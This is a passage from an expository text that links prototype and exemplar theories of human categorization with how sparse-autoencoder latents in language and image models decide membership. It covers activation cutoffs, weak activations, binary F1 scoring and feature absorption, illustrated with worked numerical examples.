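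They worked through a small case with four two-valued attributes, coded as 0 or 1. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The prototypes, made from the commonest value of each attribute, are 1111 and 0000. A new item, 0101, matches each prototype on two attributes, so a prototype model that weights the attributes equally can't choose between them. If every mismatch has a value of 0.3, the context model gives:

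a = 0.3² + 0.3³ + 0.3 = 0.417

b = 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.27

The probability of A is about 0.61, mostly because the new item differs from 0001 on just one attribute.

More generally, one close neighbour and one distant neighbour contribute more similarity than two at an intermediate distance. Neighbours with one and three mismatches contribute s + s³, while two neighbours with two mismatches each together contribute 2s². The difference is s(1 − s)², which is positive for any s between 0 and 1. So if two items are equally far from the prototype, the one with more close neighbours in its own category should be easier, which prototype models don't predict. Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, and the context model consistently explained the results better.

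Much of the later argument was about one pair of categories from this work, usually called the 5/4 structure. Braunlich and Love (2018) list its nine training items in *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*. For each item, the last two columns of the table give the number of other training items that differ from it on a single attribute.

| Item | Attributes | Close neighbours in A | Close neighbours in B |
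|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1000 | 1 | 2 |
| A2 | 1010 | 2 | 0 |
| A3 | 0100 | 0 | 1 |
| A4 | 0010 | 1 | 0 |
| A5 | 0001 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 1100 | 2 | 0 |
| B2 | 1001 | 2 | 0 |
| B3 | 0111 | 0 | 1 |
| B4 | 1111 | 0 | 1 |

The prototype of A is 0000. A1 differs from it on one attribute and A2 on two, so a prototype model with equal weights predicts that A1 is easier to classify. But A2 has two close neighbours in its own category and none in B, while most of A1's close neighbours are in B. With the mismatch value again set to 0.3, the context model predicts that A1 will be classified correctly with probability 0.71 and A2 with probability 0.85. In the early experiments, people did find A2 easier.

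### The generalized context model

Robert Nosofsky, a psychologist at Indiana University, extended the context model in the 1980s to attributes that vary continuously. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), people represent a category such as birds by storing individual examples in memory, and classify new objects by their similarity to those examples. In a common version the calculation has three steps:

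d(x, y) = c·(w₁·|x₁ − y₁| + … + wₙ·|xₙ − yₙ|)

s(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y))

P(A) = aᵞ / (aᵞ + bᵞ)

The *attention weights*, w₁ to wₙ, add up to 1 and show how much each attribute matters. The *sensitivity*, c, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. As before, a and b are the total similarities to the stored members of A and B, and γ controls how consistently people choose the category with the higher total.

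*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* shows that summing the differences across attributes and then taking the exponential gives a multiplicative rule like Medin and Schaffer's, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. A mismatch of one unit on the first attribute multiplies the similarity by exp(−c·w₁).

Attention can change how similar two things are. Suppose objects vary in colour and size, c is 2 and both weights are 0.5. Two objects that differ by one unit in colour have a similarity of exp(−1), or about 0.37, and so do two that differ by one unit in size. If the person learns that only colour matters and gives it all the weight, the first similarity drops to about 0.14 and the second rises to 1. The category's boundary can therefore move a long way even when the stored examples stay the same.

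The exemplar model's predictions also depend on the shape of the similarity curve. Roger Shepard proposed the exponential as a universal law of generalization, but Nosofsky (1988) reported that a bell-shaped curve, exp(−d²), had fit his own data better in detailed analyses. In the example with lengths, this curve would raise the model's probability of A from 0.67 to about 0.95, because B's members at 5 and 6, two or three units away, would hardly count.

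### Rules, clusters and partial averages

People may also learn a rule and memorize its exceptions. Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley modeled this in 1994 with *RULEX*, short for "rule plus exception". The algorithm first searches for a single attribute that sorts every item correctly. If it finds none, it accepts a rule that works for most items or tries a combination of attributes. It then stores the exceptions, often with only some of their attributes. To classify an item, it checks the exceptions first and uses the rule only if none matches. The model therefore doesn't apply the general rule to the exceptions, which at least superficially resembles absorption.

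In the 5/4 structure, the rule "0 on the second attribute means A" correctly classifies seven of the nine items, all except A3 and B2. A rule on the fourth attribute also classifies seven correctly, all except A5 and B1. If some people learn one rule and some the other, their average answers can look like the output of an exemplar model even though nobody compared items with stored examples. According to *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, the two kinds of theory often make the same predictions. In the experiments it reviews, people used rules when the items were easy to confuse and exemplars when they were distinct, so neither theory was right in every case.

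SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis described in 2004, stores clusters, starting with one centred on the first item. Each later item joins the most similar cluster and moves that cluster's centre towards itself, unless the cluster predicts the wrong category. In that case, the item starts a new cluster. Without category labels, an item starts a new cluster if it is too unlike the existing ones. Only the closest cluster determines the response.

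Here is a simplified version, using the lengths from earlier in the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9. The first three items form a cluster around 2. The item at 5 is closest to that cluster, which wrongly predicts A, so it starts a second cluster, and the item at 6 joins it. The item at 9 is closest to the second cluster, which wrongly predicts B, so it starts a third. The new object at 8 is then closest to the cluster at 9 and counts as an A. The clusters depend on the order of the items. If the item at 9 had come second, the only existing cluster would have correctly predicted A, so 9 would have joined 1 in that cluster.

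Some familiar categories seem to need more than one cluster. Small spoons are usually metal and large ones are often wooden, so an average spoon would be medium-sized and partly wood, which is not much like any real spoon.

The *varying abstraction model*, from Wolf Vanpaemel and Gert Storms (2008), covers the range between the prototype and exemplar models. It divides each category's members into groups, averages each group, and applies the exemplar formula to the averages. One group per category gives the prototype model, and one group per member gives the exemplar model. Four members can be grouped in 15 ways and two members in 2 ways, so the example with lengths has 30 versions. If A has one group for 1, 2 and 3 and another for 9, while B's members stay separate, the object at 8 has a 0.67 chance of being an A, the same as in the full exemplar model to two decimal places. Averaging 1,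 2 and 3 barely changes the result because they are close together and far from the new object. If B's members are averaged too, the chance rises to 0.82, mainly because B then contributes one similarity instead of two.

Vanpaemel and Storms applied their model to four published data sets that other researchers had used to argue against abstraction, and found support for partial averaging. Because the model allows so many groupings, one may fit well by chance. The result is therefore better evidence against a strict choice between prototype and exemplar models than for any particular grouping.

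These models overlap mathematically. In *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* (1991), Nosofsky proved that John Anderson's *rational model*, another cluster model, reduces to the context model when every cluster contains a single exemplar. Love's *Categorization* describes a similar pattern across the field, where newer models can reproduce the behaviour of the earlier models they developed from. The number of clusters is therefore often a matter of degree, somewhat like the width of a sparse dictionary.

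### The dispute over which model fits

David Smith and John Paul Minda argued in the late 1990s that exemplar models owed much of their success to the categories researchers had chosen. In 2000, they reviewed 30 sets of results from the 5/4 structure. Its categories are small and their members aren't very similar to one another, so participants have little to average into a prototype and can memorize the nine items instead. Smith and Minda found that a prototype model with some added memory for the training items could also explain the results. In their earlier experiments with larger, better-separated categories, prototype models had fitted better, especially early in learning.

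Nosofsky and his colleagues replied that an exemplar model could explain these results too. Nosofsky and Johansen argued in 2000 that findings that seemed to require several mental systems could come from one exemplar system if attention and sensitivity change with the task. They also noted that a prototype often has an advantage in an exemplar model because it resembles many stored items, whereas a training item may closely resemble only itself.

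Part of the dispute was about γ. If γ is 1, the exemplar model predicts that a person will choose A about 67% of the time when the totals are 0.378 and 0.185. People often respond more consistently than that, and with γ at 3 the model predicts about 89%. A prototype model with exponential similarity gains no flexibility from γ, because raising exp(−c·d) to the power γ is the same as multiplying c by γ. So leaving γ out limits only the exemplar model. Smith and Minda objected that including it makes the exemplar model needlessly complex and lets it mimic a prototype model. Jay Myung, Mark Pitt and Daniel Navarro found in 2007 that γ can add complexity but doesn't necessarily produce mimicry.

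*Exemplars and prototypes in natural language concepts* (2008) used exemplar and prototype models to predict typicality ratings for 12 general everyday concepts. The exemplar model better predicted both average ratings and those of individual participants. However, its "exemplars" were kinds within each category. For birds, these would be kinds such as robins, rather than particular robins someone remembers, and a representation of robins in general is already an abstraction. The result is evidence against a single summary for each general category, but it doesn't show whether people average individual robins into a summary of robins.

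Lawrence Barsalou raised a more basic objection in 1990. Behaviour depends on both what people store and how they use it, so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. For example, a person could remember all six lengths, average the lengths in each category only when asked about the object at 8, and then compare the object with the averages. She would store only exemplars but give A a probability of 0.15, the same as the prototype model.

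Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score is another example. It can be calculated by comparing an item with a summary of the category or, with the same result, by comparing it with every member, counting the attributes each pair shares, and adding up the counts. When similarity is additive in this way, typicality ratings cannot show which calculation a person did.

Experiments can still rule out particular combinations of storage and process. For instance, an equally weighted prototype of the 5/4 structure can't make A2 easier than A1, and a summary that records only the average of each category can't recover the stray member at 9. Experiments can therefore show what information people must have kept, but it is harder to tell whether people kept it as separate memories or as a sufficiently detailed summary.

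### Evidence from brain imaging

Brain activity might help distinguish prototype models from exemplar models when behaviour doesn't. Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, trained 20 people on the 5/4 structure and scanned them while they classified the nine training items and seven new ones. The two models explained the behaviour about equally well for all but one participant. But they made different predictions about an item's total similarity to everything stored in the model, across all categories. For example, an item identical to a prototype has a very high total in the prototype model but may have an unremarkable one in the exemplar model.

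The researchers trained a pattern classifier to predict each model's totals from activity across the whole brain. The exemplar model's totals matched brain activity better in 13 participants and the prototype model's in one, with no clear difference in the other six. When they tested the method on brain data simulated from each model, it identified the correct model. This is good evidence that people use exemplars in this task, but the task used the same small categories that Smith and Minda had said encourage memorization.

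In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) designed a task to encourage both prototype and exemplar strategies. Participants learned two species of cartoon animal that varied on eight attributes, and every training animal differed from its species' prototype on two of them. In the final test, the prototype model best fit the behaviour of about two thirds of the 29 people analysed. During learning, though, people classified the training animals correctly 83% of the time and new animals equally far from the prototype only 77% of the time, a gap that a pure prototype model can't explain.

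The scans taken during learning showed signs of both strategies. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobe) and the front of the hippocampus tracked similarity to prototypes, while activity in parts of the lateral frontal and parietal cortex tracked similarity to exemplars. By the final test, only the prototype signals remained. The evidence was mixed, though, because neither prototype region tracked prototypes significantly better than exemplars during learning.

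Later studies haven't agreed on where these signals are. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (2022) also found both signals in a single task, but with prototype signals mainly in visual and parietal areas and exemplar signals in the hippocampus. It reported a high probability that there were no prototype signals in the hippocampus or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* (2026), a study of autistic adolescents, found prototype signals in four clusters, including parietal areas on both sides of the brain, and an exemplar signal in just one, in the visual cortex.

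People can probably form both prototype and exemplar representations, in proportions that depend on the task. It is much less clear that either kind is stored in a fixed part of the brain. A region whose activity rises with similarity to a prototype does not necessarily store that prototype, since it could be responding to a comparison made elsewhere.

### Conceptual spaces and sharp borders

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric theory in which things are points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness and weight, and concepts are regions of that space. He argued that natural concepts are *convex*, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. For example, if two shades are both red, every shade between them should be red too. Gerhard Jäger found in 2010 that colour names in 110 languages mostly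 fit this pattern.

Prototypes offer a simple explanation. Suppose each point belongs to the category with the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, a point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q when:

‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖²

If one multiplies out both sides, the term ‖x‖² cancels, which leaves:

2(q − p)·x < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

This adds up x's coordinates with fixed weights and compares the total with a cutoff, so the border between two categories is flat (a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three). A category with several neighbours occupies the region on its own side of all its borders, and such a region is always convex. But the proof depends on the measure of distance. With the generalized context model's attribute-by-attribute distances, the regions can be non-convex in two or more dimensions.

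Always choosing the nearest prototype produces a sharp border, even though similarity to the prototype changes gradually. In the example with lengths, the border lies at 4.625, so an object at 4.6 is an A and one at 4.7 is a B, although the prototype model gives them nearly equal chances of being an A (0.51 and 0.46). Members of A still range from typical to marginal. A category can therefore have typicality effects and a crisp boundary without a definition, and a crisp boundary in someone's answers doesn't show that the person stored a boundary.

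The border also depends on which other categories are in the space. If the person learned a third category with a prototype at 7.5, an object at 7 would stop being a B, although B's prototype would still be at 5.5. Every point has a nearest prototype, so the model would assign even an object of length 100 to some category, however little it resembled any of the prototypes. To allow the answer "none of these", the model also needs a minimum similarity, as in Hampton's threshold model.

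McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed their minds about how to classify bookends, which doesn't fit very well with sharp borders. Igor Douven and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a category may have a whole area of equally good prototypes rather than a single point. Choosing one point from each category's area sets the borders, and different choices put them in slightly different places. Things that fall in the same category under every choice are clear cases, and the rest form a borderline zone with some width.

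Convexity is a stronger requirement than crispness. Even numbers form an exact category, but they aren't convex on the number line, because 3 lies between 2 and 4. A category with several prototypes need not be convex either. Suppose A has prototypes at 2 and 9, and B has one at 5.5. A then covers everything below 3.75 or above 7.25. Both borders are sharp, but no single cutoff on length separates A from B.

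## How a dictionary latent decides what belongs

A dictionary latent is a little like Hampton's threshold model because both combine a graded quantity with a cutoff. The encoder first gives the latent a *score*, s = e·h + b, where e is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and b is its bias. The score can be positive or negative. An *activation function* then sets low scores to zero and passes the others on as activations. For a fixed cutoff, the border between inactive and active is flat, like the border between two prototypes. Common activation functions place the cutoff differently.

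### Where each activation function cuts

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is active only on inputs that score above zero. Training adjusts the latent's bias, which changes which inputs do. When an input scores just above zero, the latent's activation is small and barely affects the reconstructed vector.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, θ, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes. Scores above θ pass through unchanged and the rest become zero, so the activation jumps from 0 to θ at the threshold.

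*AbsTopK* (2025) derives both functions from sparsity penalties. The idea is easiest to see with a single latent that has score s and needs an activation a of zero or more. Suppose being active at all costs λ, and a mismatch between a and s costs ½(a − s)². Keeping the score costs λ and dropping it costs s²/2, so the latent should be active only when:

s > √(2λ)

This is JumpReLU with θ = √(2λ). If the cost is λ·a instead, the best activation is s − λ when that is positive and zero otherwise, which becomes ReLU as λ shrinks towards zero. The JumpReLU cutoff is therefore the score at which an activation improves the reconstruction enough to be worth its cost. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 moves it from 1 to 2, and the latent goes silent on every input that scored between 1 and 2, although neither the inputs nor the model has changed. (In practice, training would adjust the encoder too.)

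TopK keeps only the k highest scores on each input, so a simple input gets as many active latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as a rigid constraint. BatchTopK relaxes it by keeping the b×k highest scores across a batch of b inputs. During training, a latent's activation on one text can therefore depend on the other texts in the batch. To avoid this after training, researchers replace the batch-wide selection with a single threshold estimated from the training data, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) explains.

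| Activation function | The latent is active if its score is | Can other latents' scores change this? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above zero | No |
| JumpReLU | above the latent's own threshold | No |
| TopK | positive and among the k highest on the input | Yes |
| BatchTopK, in training | positive and among the b×k highest in the batch | Yes, even on other inputs |
| BatchTopK, in use | above one threshold shared by all latents | No |

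*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. If a latent's scores are generally low, a shared threshold may exclude many members that a threshold set for that latent would have kept.

### Robin, hawk, penguin and bat

Suppose a latent for birds gives "robin" a score of 3.0, "hawk" 2.4, "penguin" 0.9 and "bat" 0.6. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens as the cutoff rises.

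| Cutoff | Active on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | robin, hawk, penguin, bat | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | robin, hawk, penguin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | robin, hawk | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The penguin is the first bird to drop out because its score is closest to the cutoff. Someone who looked only at the activations in the last row would see that the latent doesn't fire on "penguin", but the scores still rank all three birds above the bat, so the latent's direction is fine and only the cutoff is wrong.

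If the penguin scored 0.6 and the bat 0.9, any cutoff low enough to include the penguin would also include the bat. Fixing this would require a different direction or a second latent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a practical version of the problem. An alarm that shuts down an AI when a "code error" latent is active would often go off when there is no error, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

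Under TopK, whether the bird latent activates on a penguin depends on what else is in the text. If k is 2, the bird latent's score of 0.9 might be one of the two highest in a plain list of animals. In a sentence about penguins diving under sea ice, latents for ice and swimming might score 2.0 and 1.5, and the bird latent would be set to zero despite having the same score as before. A robin's score of 3.0 is more likely to be in the top two, but two stronger latents could exclude it too.

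This competition can also leave a gap in the middle of a category. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives an example in which inputs lie on a line, k is again 2, and three latents have scores of 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. The first latent is active at x = −2 and at x = 2 but not at x = 0, where the other two both score 2, even though its own score is the same at all three points. Its category isn't convex in Gärdenfors's sense, since a point between two members is not a member.

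Real dictionaries also show the effect. *A Geometric View* examined tokens on which the latent for a first letter was inactive while a more specific latent was active. In TopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with k = 20, the inactive latent's score was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. So the score usually reflected the letter, but other latents outranked it. In dictionaries with k at 80 or more, the inactive latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, far below the cutoff, so raising k slightly would usually not have activated it.

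### What activation strength measures

A latent's activation strength could measure several things besides degree of category membership, so a weaker activation on a penguin than on a robin doesn't necessarily make the penguin less of a bird. A latent for anger might activate more strongly on "furious" than on "annoyed" because the anger is more intense, although both words are clearly about anger. A latent for robins might activate weakly on "a small reddish shape at the feeder" because the model has low confidence that the shape is a robin, or on a long paragraph that mentions a robin once because little of the text is about robins.

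The training objective gives no reason to prefer any of these readings. It only makes a latent's strength measure how much of its direction helps to rebuild the activation vector. What that strength means depends on what the model uses length along that direction for, which may well differ between latents.

Some of the strength may come from other features, because overlapping features each add a little to the scores of one another's latents. If the bird latent's encoder direction has an overlap of 0.2 with the direction for flying, and "bat" has flying at strength 3, flying contributes 0.6. That would account for the bat's whole score even if the model didn't represent bats as birdlike at all.

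*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that latents become less specific as their activation weakens, and offers several possible explanations. Activation strength might reflect confidence, or latents might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The pattern might also come from interference between features, flaws in the dictionary, or labels that slightly misdescribe what the latent does. The paper's measurements weren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

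### Weak activations

Anthropic's 2023 dictionary for a one-layer model already showed this pattern. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic script made up only 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. So most of the weakest activations were false positives if we take the label literally. They were still informative, since 25% is about 190 times the base rate.

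Arabic script is easy to check by computer, but most categories are not. In their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, Templeton and colleagues chose four latents with straightforward interpretations and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating examples matched each latent's label. The strongest activations all fitted the labels very well. Weaker activations occurred on related things, so the Golden Gate Bridge latent also responded to other bridges and monuments. A latent for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

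Templeton and colleagues weren't very worried about this, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They had also seen that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve specificity with little loss of accuracy in the rebuilt vectors. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to describe what a latent mainly does, but it helps less in finding a category's boundary, because rounding removes doubtful members along with the noise. Specificity is also a form of precision, and they said they found it harder to measure how reliably a latent responds to text that fits its label.

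Weak activations are still harder to interpret than strong ones in newer dictionaries. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes activations as most interpretable in the highest quantiles. It counts a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning well enough to tell activating examples from non-activating ones, which is hard near the boundary between the two. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that many latents are uninterpretable at low strengths, while evaluations often concentrate on high ones. It therefore restricts activations to 0 and 1, so that no information can be hidden in the exact strength. Such a dictionary would have to represent "annoyed" and "furious" with different sets of latents rather than different strengths of one latent.

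For each letter and each of 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, *A Geometric View* found the smallest latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. In 55% of cases, the latent was active on nearly all of those tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. Many of the extra tokens had the letter as their second letter, so a label like "b near the start" would fit better than "starts with b". This suggests that some apparent false alarms come from the label.

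The few tokens that these broad latents missed were mostly not English. For example, the latent for b missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". Probes identified the first letter of about 97% of the tokens the latents covered but only 36% of those they missed, so the model seems to represent the first letter weakly in the missed tokens. In these cases the latent's boundary matches a real difference in the model, even though all the missed words start with the latent's letter.

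### Graded strength that works like a switch

A latent can activate at many strengths while the model responds as if there were only two. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in Dora-VAE, a model that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional objects. They trained a BatchTopK dictionary with 512 latents, about eight of them active at a time, on the model's representations of 53,000 objects.

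Most latents represented position along an axis. Each was active in one or more stripes and mostly inactive elsewhere, rather than getting steadily stronger as a point moved along the axis, which would have let three latents give any location. When the researchers gradually removed one of these latents, parts of the object vanished and reappeared somewhere else instead of sliding across.

To test this more widely, Miao and colleagues chose 16 latents for each object and removed each one in steps of 5%, which gave 848,000 removals. They measured the error in the rebuilt object at every step. The error typically changed little at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off. Removals with a larger total effect had sharper jumps, usually about halfway through. For removals with little effect, the jump tended to come earlier or later, depending on the latent. They speculate that the model shifts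 interference onto its less important features.

The levelling-off is stronger evidence of a switch than the slow start. If the output changed in proportion to the latent's strength, the squared error would grow roughly as the square of the amount removed, which also starts slowly but never flattens. But the switch may not be in the features. The second half of Dora-VAE predicts whether the object occupies each point in space. Because that is close to a yes-or-no question, this half of the model could turn a gradual change in its input into a sudden change in its output.

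Language models may behave differently. In Anthropic's one-layer model, a latent's effect on next-token scores is roughly proportional to its strength, so there is no comparable switch. Some latents still separated tokens more cleanly than others. The Arabic latent favoured a fairly distinct group of tokens, while the effects of a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) varied more gradually across tokens. The researchers attributed the difference to ambiguity, since a token like "fr" is common in base64 but also stands for French, whereas few tokens are ambiguous between Arabic script and anything else. On this evidence, how discrete a latent looks depends on both its category and the part of the network that uses it.

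### Scoring with yes-or-no labels

Many tests of latents ignore how strongly they activate. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared latents for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, with labels people had given to photographs. One dataset labels 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and the other labels 80 kinds of object. The researchers counted a latent as present whenever its activation was above zero and used F1 to find the latents that best matched each label.

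For CLIP, the matched latents did much worse than probes trained with the labels, though groups of up to three latents did better than single ones. The researchers then used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute or object, to check whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should. This is a stronger test than matching alone, because a latent can match "sports ball" just by responding to tennis scenes. Some dictionaries with better matches did worse on this editing test.

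Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore activation strength. They argue that a latent whose strength encodes several distinct concepts hasn't separated them properly and should score lower. They also tried a matching method that uses strength. It did much worse than the yes-or-no method on the bird labels, and was competitive on the object labels only with small and medium dictionaries. On the edited pictures, the yes-or-no method did better in almost every case.

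This comparison favours the yes-or-no method, however, because the edited-picture test also counts only whether latents are above zero. If removing the stripes from a bird's breast cuts a latent's activation from 5 to 0.1, the test records no change. The matching score also treats each label as yes or no, even though the bird dataset includes the annotators' confidence in it, so a partly striped breast has to count as either striped or not striped.

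Computing F1 on binarized activations assumes that the category is crisp. Suppose one latent has activations of 3.0, 2.4 and 0.9 on robin, hawk and penguin, another has 1.0 on all three, and both have zero on the bat. If any activation above zero counts as active, both get a perfect F1 for "bird", although only the first distinguishes among the birds. A latent that is active on the bat gets the same penalty whether its activation is 0.01 or 3. A high F1 can show that a latent's boundary agrees with a label, but not whether the model's own feature is graded or all-or-none. A low F1 may mean only that the cutoff is in the wrong place, for example if it excludes the penguin. Reporting precision and recall at several cutoffs would reveal this problem, and comparing the raw activations with graded human judgements would test whether the gradation is meaningful.

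## Why a general latent falls silent on some members

In the invented bird example, the bird latent missed the penguin because the penguin's score was close to the cutoff. The starts-with-S latent's failure to activate on "short" needs another explanation, because the word clearly starts with S and the model spells it correctly. Chanin and colleagues trace such gaps to the sparsity penalty. If a specific feature occurs only alongside a general one, the dictionary's penalty is lower when the specific latent carries both directions and the general latent stays inactive.

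### A cheaper way to rebuild the same vector

Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. Each feature had strength 1 when present. One feature, the parent, was present in 25% of inputs, and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features, the child, occur only with the parent, still in 5% of inputs. The SAE learned the two unrelated features as well as before, but the parent's latent did not activate on inputs that contained the child.

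The parent's direction is u and the child's direction is w, both of length one. The table compares two dictionaries. In the separate dictionary, the parent's latent has direction u and the child's latent has direction w. In the merged dictionary, the parent's latent still has direction u, but the child's latent has direction (u + w)/√2, which also has length one.

| Input | Share of inputs | Strengths in the separate dictionary (parent, child) | Strengths in the merged dictionary (parent, child) |
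|---|---|---|---|
| u (parent alone) | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| u + w (both) | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly. The expected sums of the latents' strengths, which the penalty multiplies by λ, are:

separate: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

merged: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27

The average number of active latents also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25. Because merging doesn't reduce accuracy, even a tiny penalty favours it, and λ in this experiment was only 0.00003.

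The encoder silences the parent's latent. If the latent's encoder row is u − w, its score is 1 when the parent occurs alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when the child occurs too. Its decoder direction is still exactly u, so inspecting only that direction would not reveal the problem.

The proof in *A is for Absorption* covers a continuous range of dictionaries between these two. A number δ runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (merged), and the parent's latent has strength 1 − δ when both features are present. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, so the expected sum is 0.20 + 0.05·(2 − δ), which falls from 0.30 to 0.25. With the length fixed at one, the child's latent needs a strength of √(1 + δ²), and the sum becomes:

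0.20 + 0.05·(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

This also falls throughout, to about 0.27. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and each step towards merging is an improvement, which helps absorption happen. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares dictionaries only within this one range, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. But the SAE in the experiment was free to learn other solutions, and it learned the merged one.

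Dropping the penalty on activation strength doesn't remove the incentive to merge. TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents, so merging frees one that can represent something else and improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues saw clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features.

Absorption depends on the encoder and decoder having different directions. In an SAE with *tied* weights, each latent uses the same direction for both. A parent's latent with the direction u then scores 1 whether or not the child is present, so no fixed cutoff can silence it in only one case. In toy experiments, SAEs with tied weights recovered the true features, even with ten features packed into nine dimensions, though in that case they no longer rebuilt the vectors perfectly. The argument fails for TopK, which keeps only the k highest-scoring latents. If k is 1, the merged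 dictionary works even with tied weights. When both features are present, TopK keeps the child's latent, which scores 1.41 to the parent's 1. When the parent is alone, the child's latent scores only 0.71, so TopK keeps the parent's.

### When the parent's latent only weakens

So far the parent has always had strength 1. Chanin and colleagues let its strength vary and found that the parent's latent sometimes stayed weakly active when the child was present. They call this *partial absorption*. The table gives their sample inputs.

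| True strength of parent | True strength of child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers follow from simple geometry. If the child's latent has strength 1.27 and supplies one unit of w, it must also supply √(1.27² − 1²), or about 0.78, of u. The parent's latent supplies the remaining u, which is 0.22 when the parent's true strength is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0.9. When it is 0.75, the child's latent already supplies enough u, so the parent's latent is silent.

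Partial absorption therefore leaves a gap with a gradual boundary in the parent latent's coverage. Among inputs that contain the child feature, the parent latent stops firing first where the parent feature is weakest. If a model represented "bird" more weakly for some penguins than for others, absorption by a penguin latent could make the bird latent miss those penguins first, in a pattern that looked like an effect of typicality.

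The effect also occurs when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, the parent was present for 95% of the child's occurrences. The parent's latent then had strength 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. A similar setup with a stronger sparsity penalty produced complete silence. This matters for real text because loose associations between features are much more common than strict nesting.

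### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They applied the dictionary to the activation vector at the new word, then added the dictionary's reconstruction error back so that inserting the dictionary didn't by itself change the model's answer.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". Latent 1085 activates on variants of the word "short", including "SHORT". On "short", latent 1085 activates but latent 6510 does not, as in the toy model.

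Latent 1085's cosine similarity with the direction of a probe for the initial S is 0.12 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates on "short" at roughly five times latent 6510's strength, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have.

Shi and colleagues then set individual latents to zero on "short" and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The scores are logarithmic, so a drop of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical other letter by a factor of about 400.

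Latent 1085 presumably also carries information about what "short" means, and zeroing it removes that too. So the researchers repeated the experiment after subtracting the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe's. Zeroing what remained had no significant effect. The model had been relying on the S component, which the dictionary had included in the latent for "short".

### How often it happens

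Chanin and colleagues turn this case into a test they could run on hundreds of dictionaries. A letter may be split across several latents, such as one for lowercase and one for uppercase, so they first find the set of latents that together represent the letter. They add a latent to the set if doing so raises the F1 of a small classifier by more than 0.03. They then collect the words on which none of these latents activates even though a probe correctly identifies the letter. For those words, they estimate how much each remaining latent contributes to the model's answer.

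A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one. The rate is:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

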